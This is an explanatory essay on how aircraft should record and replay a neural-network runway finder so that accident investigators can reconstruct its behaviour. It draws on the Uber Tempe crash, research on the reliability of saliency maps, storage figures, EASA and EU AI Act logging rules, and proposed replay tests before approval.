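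The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the operator began steering with 0.02 seconds left.

If Uber had logged only steering and braking commands, investigators would have learned little except that the car didn't brake in time. A blocked sensor, a crashed computer or a wrong classification could each have caused that.

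Investigators can also use the logged speeds to estimate the effect of harder braking. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have made little difference on its own.

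The records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the system's tablet, which displayed the route and let her note unusual events. The tablet's record showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show, and a camera facing her showed that she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

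The log lists the labels the system assigned, so investigators can see that the classification kept changing but not what in the lidar data made it change. A slight delay in communication also kept the NTSB from determining whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took over.

A more serious weakness is that Uber supplied the log and prepared the playback of sensor data that investigators asked for. The investigators compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the car's movements matched. This independently checked the speeds, but Volvo's modules had no record of how Uber's system had classified the woman.

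Volvo later found in simulations that, with ideal sensors, its standard emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. That braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber found in its own simulation that its software from September 2018 would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. Neither company's simulations re-ran the software version that was driving that night, so they can't confirm why it failed.

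### Getting the same answer twice

Replay would provide that confirmation. If investigators feed the recorded images into the network and get every recorded output back, they know that they have the right model and that the computer was working properly. They can then experiment on it. For the runway finder, they would need:

- the exact images the network received, with the time of each one, because a busy computer may have skipped some
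- the weights, in the rounded form that ran on the aircraft
- the software around the network, including the code that crops and shrinks each frame
- the system's internal state, meaning whatever it carried over from earlier frames
- a computer that does the arithmetic in the same way

An accurate replay depends on the finder's internal state, which is easy to forget to record. If the finder smooths its reported position over the last two seconds, a replay that starts halfway down the approach lacks the earlier positions, so its first two seconds will differ from what the aircraft calculated. The recorder has to store either the state at regular intervals or every frame from the moment the crew engage the finder.

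A less obvious problem is that the order of arithmetic can change the result. A computer that stores numbers in 32-bit floating point keeps only about seven digits of each, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing, and subtracting 100 million afterwards leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fast processors split long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order on each run.

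The resulting differences are usually too small to matter, except near a threshold. For example, the finder might withdraw its guidance when confidence falls below 90%. If the aircraft calculated 90.00001% and the replay calculated 89.99999%, the replay would show a warning that the crew never received. Whole-number arithmetic avoids this because the order of addition doesn't affect the total, as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. A network whose weights and values are rounded to eight-bit whole numbers is therefore easier to replay exactly, though the rounding makes it somewhat less accurate.

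To identify the model, the computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from all the weights and software each time it starts. Changing even one weight changes the hash. A common type is only 32 bytes long, so there is no good reason to leave it out of the recorder. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the AI Act's logging rules, also suggests giving each dataset and training run its own identifier. Investigators could then check whether the training images included any taxiways like the one where the aeroplane landed.

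### Pictures that only look like explanations

An exact replay shows what the network calculated but not why. The usual tool for explaining why is a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output most. EASA lists saliency maps among the methods that might explain individual outputs, but it calls the list illustrative and expects research to change it.

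Some popular kinds of such maps fail tests of whether they reflect what the network does. In tests published in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A faithful map should degrade as the network loses what it has learned. Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the layers nearest the output became random. These methods mostly traced edges in the image. Simpler methods based on plain gradients passed the test.

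In a different test in 2019, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a method rated most important, retrained the network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. The same year, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could transform the map of important pixels without changing the network's answer.

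A method that only traces edges could mislead investigators, particularly with runways, which have long, sharp edges. If it outlined the taxiway clearly, they might conclude that the taxiway's borders had misled the network, even though a network with partly random weights would have produced much the same picture.

Changing the image and running the network again gives better evidence. If the network mistakes the taxiway for the runway in the original image but finds the real runway after investigators paint out the fresh tar lines, the tar lines contributed to the error. Investigators can repeat this with the shadows, the haze and the markings. Painting something out may leave traces that also affect the network, so they should paint over harmless parts of the image as a comparison. The method requires a working replay, which is another reason to record the exact images.

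### How much memory a camera needs

An uncompressed 4K colour frame has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels of three bytes each, or about 25 MB. At 30 frames a second, that is 746 MB every second and 67 TB in 25 hours. A flight data recorder that stores 1,024 12-bit values a second needs 138 MB for the same period, about half a million times less. Ordinary video compression, at 20 megabits a second, would reduce the 67 TB to 225 GB.

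Recording is more feasible than the larger figure suggests, because the runway finder runs for only a small part of the 25 hours. The descent from 1,000 feet to touchdown takes 83 seconds, during which the finder processes 1,660 frames at 20 frames a second. The table compares what the recorder could keep from each approach, assuming the software shrinks every frame to 640 by 640 pixels for the network.

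| What the recorder keeps | Size per approach | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full frames, uncompressed | 41 GB | Replay everything after the camera |
| The shrunken frames | 2 GB | Replay the network exactly, but not the cropping and shrinking |
| Compressed video | 208 MB | Look at the scene; replay only approximately |
| 1,000 internal values per frame | 7 MB | Replay the last part of the network, without seeing the scene |
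| 20 outputs per frame, such as position, confidence and the monitor's verdict | 133 kB | Establish what the system did |

The data in the last row need almost no storage, so a manufacturer has no excuse for omitting them. The best compromise is probably to keep the outputs, the shrunken frames and the compressed video. Together they take about 2.2 GB per approach, or 22 GB for the ten approaches that an airliner might make in 25 hours. The recorder would have to write about 27 MB a second, compared with nearly 500 MB for full frames.

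Compressed video on its own isn't enough for exact replay. It saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, such as slight variations along an edge. At 3 km, where the finder's error allowance is about 2.6 pixels, even a slight shift in a runway edge matters. A replay might calculate a different distance than the aircraft did, and investigators couldn't tell whether the compression or a fault had caused the difference.

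Engineers could avoid this problem by compressing each frame before the network processes it, so that the recording is exactly what the network received. But the compression would add a short delay, and engineers would have to train and test the network on compressed images and certify the compression software as well as the network.

It is safer to record every approach and overwrite the oldest than to save memory by keeping images only when something triggers the recorder, such as a go-around, a disconnection or a warning from the monitor. The most dangerous errors produce no warning. If the aeroplane crashes, the last approaches remain in memory.

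Overwriting is a problem when an aeroplane avoids a crash and keeps flying. In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting. The crew went around at the last moment and landed safely. When the aeroplane flew again, its voice recorder overwrote the crew's conversation before anyone saved it. Images from an approach that ends in a go-around should therefore be protected from overwriting until someone has examined them.

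The aircraft could also send data to the ground. Searchers took almost two years to recover Air France 447's recorders from the Atlantic, but the short maintenance messages it had transmitted were available at once. The finder's 20 outputs per frame need only 13 kilobits a second, which a satellite link can easily carry. The shrunken frames from one approach would take about 14 minutes to send at 20 megabits a second, so most would still be on board when the aeroplane hit the ground. Transmission is therefore a useful backup for the outputs, but the aircraft would still need crash-protected memory.

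### What the AI Act and EASA ask for

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. These purposes don't include accident investigation, though the log might help with it. The article lists in detail what to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

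For other systems, *Record-keeping* says that the data to be logged under the Act depends on the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The logging duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system, but it applies to aircraft only through aviation rules. EASA's November 2025 proposal is the first step towards those rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-independent, and rules written that way are unlikely to specify how many camera frames an aircraft must keep.

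The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper is more useful to an engineer. In it, EASA asks the applicant to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue while it operates. EASA distinguishes three uses of the data: safety monitoring by the airline, continuous safety assessment by the manufacturer, and accident investigation. The table combines the first two because EASA proposes the same recording criteria for both.

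| | Continuous monitoring | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the data | The airline and the manufacturer | Official safety investigators |
| What the data must show | The nature, time and size of each deviation from expected behaviour, the inputs and outputs around it, and long-term trends | The whole sequence of inputs and outputs, any breakdown in cooperation with the crew, and unexpected behaviour |
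| Where to keep it | Anywhere suitable | In crashworthy memory that lasts without power and that searchers can find |
| What else to provide | Prompt access, and tools for studying trends | Tools for reading damaged memory and converting the data |

An airline might learn from monitoring that the finder's confidence has been falling at one airport since the lights were replaced. The manufacturer could use the same data to check whether conditions in service still match those in the operational design domain (ODD). EASA notes that one recording system may serve more than one purpose, and that it is often better to send the data to a dedicated recorder than to have the AI system store it.

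EASA's guidance has gaps that matter for the runway finder. It lists the results of ODD, output and confidence monitoring among the data recorded for continuous monitoring, which need no crash protection. An applicant who read this narrowly could store the confidence values on a device that an accident would destroy. EASA also asks for the sequence of inputs without specifying whether compressed copies are acceptable, and it doesn't ask for the model version or an exact replay. An authority could close these gaps with a few sentences in a special condition.

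Recent work by aviation bodies seems to be more about using AI in safety investigations than about investigating AI. EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management*, a presentation to an ICAO workshop, describes tools that summarise occurrence reports and fill in their mandatory fields. EASA's September 2026 paper is more relevant to investigating AI. It suggests that authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, and what may need independent assessment. Those questions concern oversight, but investigators will need answers to them too.

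### Who may see the recordings and run the model

Pilots accepted microphones in the cockpit on the understanding that the recordings would be used for safety. Annex 13 restricts releasing the recordings for other purposes unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. During routine checks that a voice recorder works, EASA would let only the airline's accountable manager and safety manager request a copy of the recording.

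The finder's camera points outwards, so its images shouldn't trouble pilots much. Recording how the crew used the finder is more sensitive. The Concept Paper suggests that investigators may need extra voice recordings, or images of what the user did at the controls. Suitable equipment has existed for years, and EASA's *Aircraft Cockpit Image Recorder Systems* (2018) sets a standard for it. Since 2000, the NTSB has urged the FAA to require cockpit image recorders, and pilots' unions have opposed them.

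The Tempe crash supports arguments both for and against filming pilots. Only the camera facing the operator could show where she was looking. But the police released footage of her within days, and prosecutors later charged her with a crime. Pilots can reasonably fear the same treatment.

A fair division would keep any cockpit images in crash-protected memory that only official investigators may open, and let the airline use the finder's own images and outputs for monitoring. Investigators would lose nothing, and the airline could still tell if the network's performance was declining.

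Manufacturers may worry about sharing a trained network's weights, because the network may have cost a great deal to develop and anyone with a copy can use it or search for images that fool it. Investigators need to run the model because they can't read its weights as they could read the code of the 737 MAX's MCAS. European law gives them free access to relevant records held by the aircraft's manufacturer and the holder of its design approval. But the network may come from a supplier in another country, and access to records doesn't give investigators the means to run the model.

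As a compromise, investigators could take the recorded images to the manufacturer's laboratory and watch the replay there. If the hash matches and the replay reproduces all 1,660 recorded outputs, the manufacturer is very unlikely to have substituted another model. This would satisfy an investigator who only wants to confirm what happened.

Relying on the manufacturer to run the system is less satisfactory for finding out why it made a decision. Investigators would have to reveal every experiment to a company that may be at fault, and ask its staff to carry them out. They might also need that staff to tell them which experiments are worth trying. It would be better for the manufacturer to deposit a sealed copy of each approved version with the authority, together with the software and equipment to run it. Investigators would open it only after an occurrence and would keep the contents confidential,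 as they already do with other design data. The copy would also remain available if the manufacturer went out of business.

### A replay test before approval

An authority should find out whether the record is good enough before an accident happens. It could stage events before approval and ask an independent team to reconstruct them from the recorder, the sealed model and the manufacturer's instructions, without help from the developers.

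The authority's staff would choose the events in secret. On a test rig, or in flight with a safety pilot, they might freeze one camera frame for two seconds, load an old version of the weights, delay the monitor's alert or disconnect the monitor from the display. At least one approach should contain no fault, so the team can't assume there is always one to find. The staff could also erase part of the memory before handing it over, to simulate damage.

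The team would have to:

- state what the finder reported, what the monitor's verdict was and what the crew received, with each time correct to within one frame, or 50 milliseconds
- replay the approach and match every recorded output, exactly if the network uses whole-number arithmetic and otherwise within a tolerance that the applicant declared in advance
- identify the fault, and support the answer by replaying the approach with the suspected cause removed

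If the authority picks each event independently from a list of ten possibilities, including "no fault", a team that guessed would identify all five events correctly only once in 100,000 attempts. Success would be good evidence that the record contains what investigators need, at least for faults like those on the list. It wouldn't show that the team could explain every strange image. To make the test harder, the authority could include an approach in which the network misread a real scene, and ask the team which feature was responsible.

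Failure would also be useful, because it would show what else to record. If the team can't distinguish a late alert from a missing one, the recorder needs to store the time at which the alert reached the display. If the replay drifts away from the recorded outputs after a few seconds, the recorder is probably missing some internal state. The team can fix these gaps at little expense before approval, but it can't recover unrecorded data after a crash.

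The authority should require a shorter version of the test whenever the developer changes the model or the flight computer. It should also repeat the test every few years with an unchanged model, because an airliner may stay in service for 30 years. By then, the laboratory computers that ran the first replay will have stopped working and the people who wrote the instructions will have retired.
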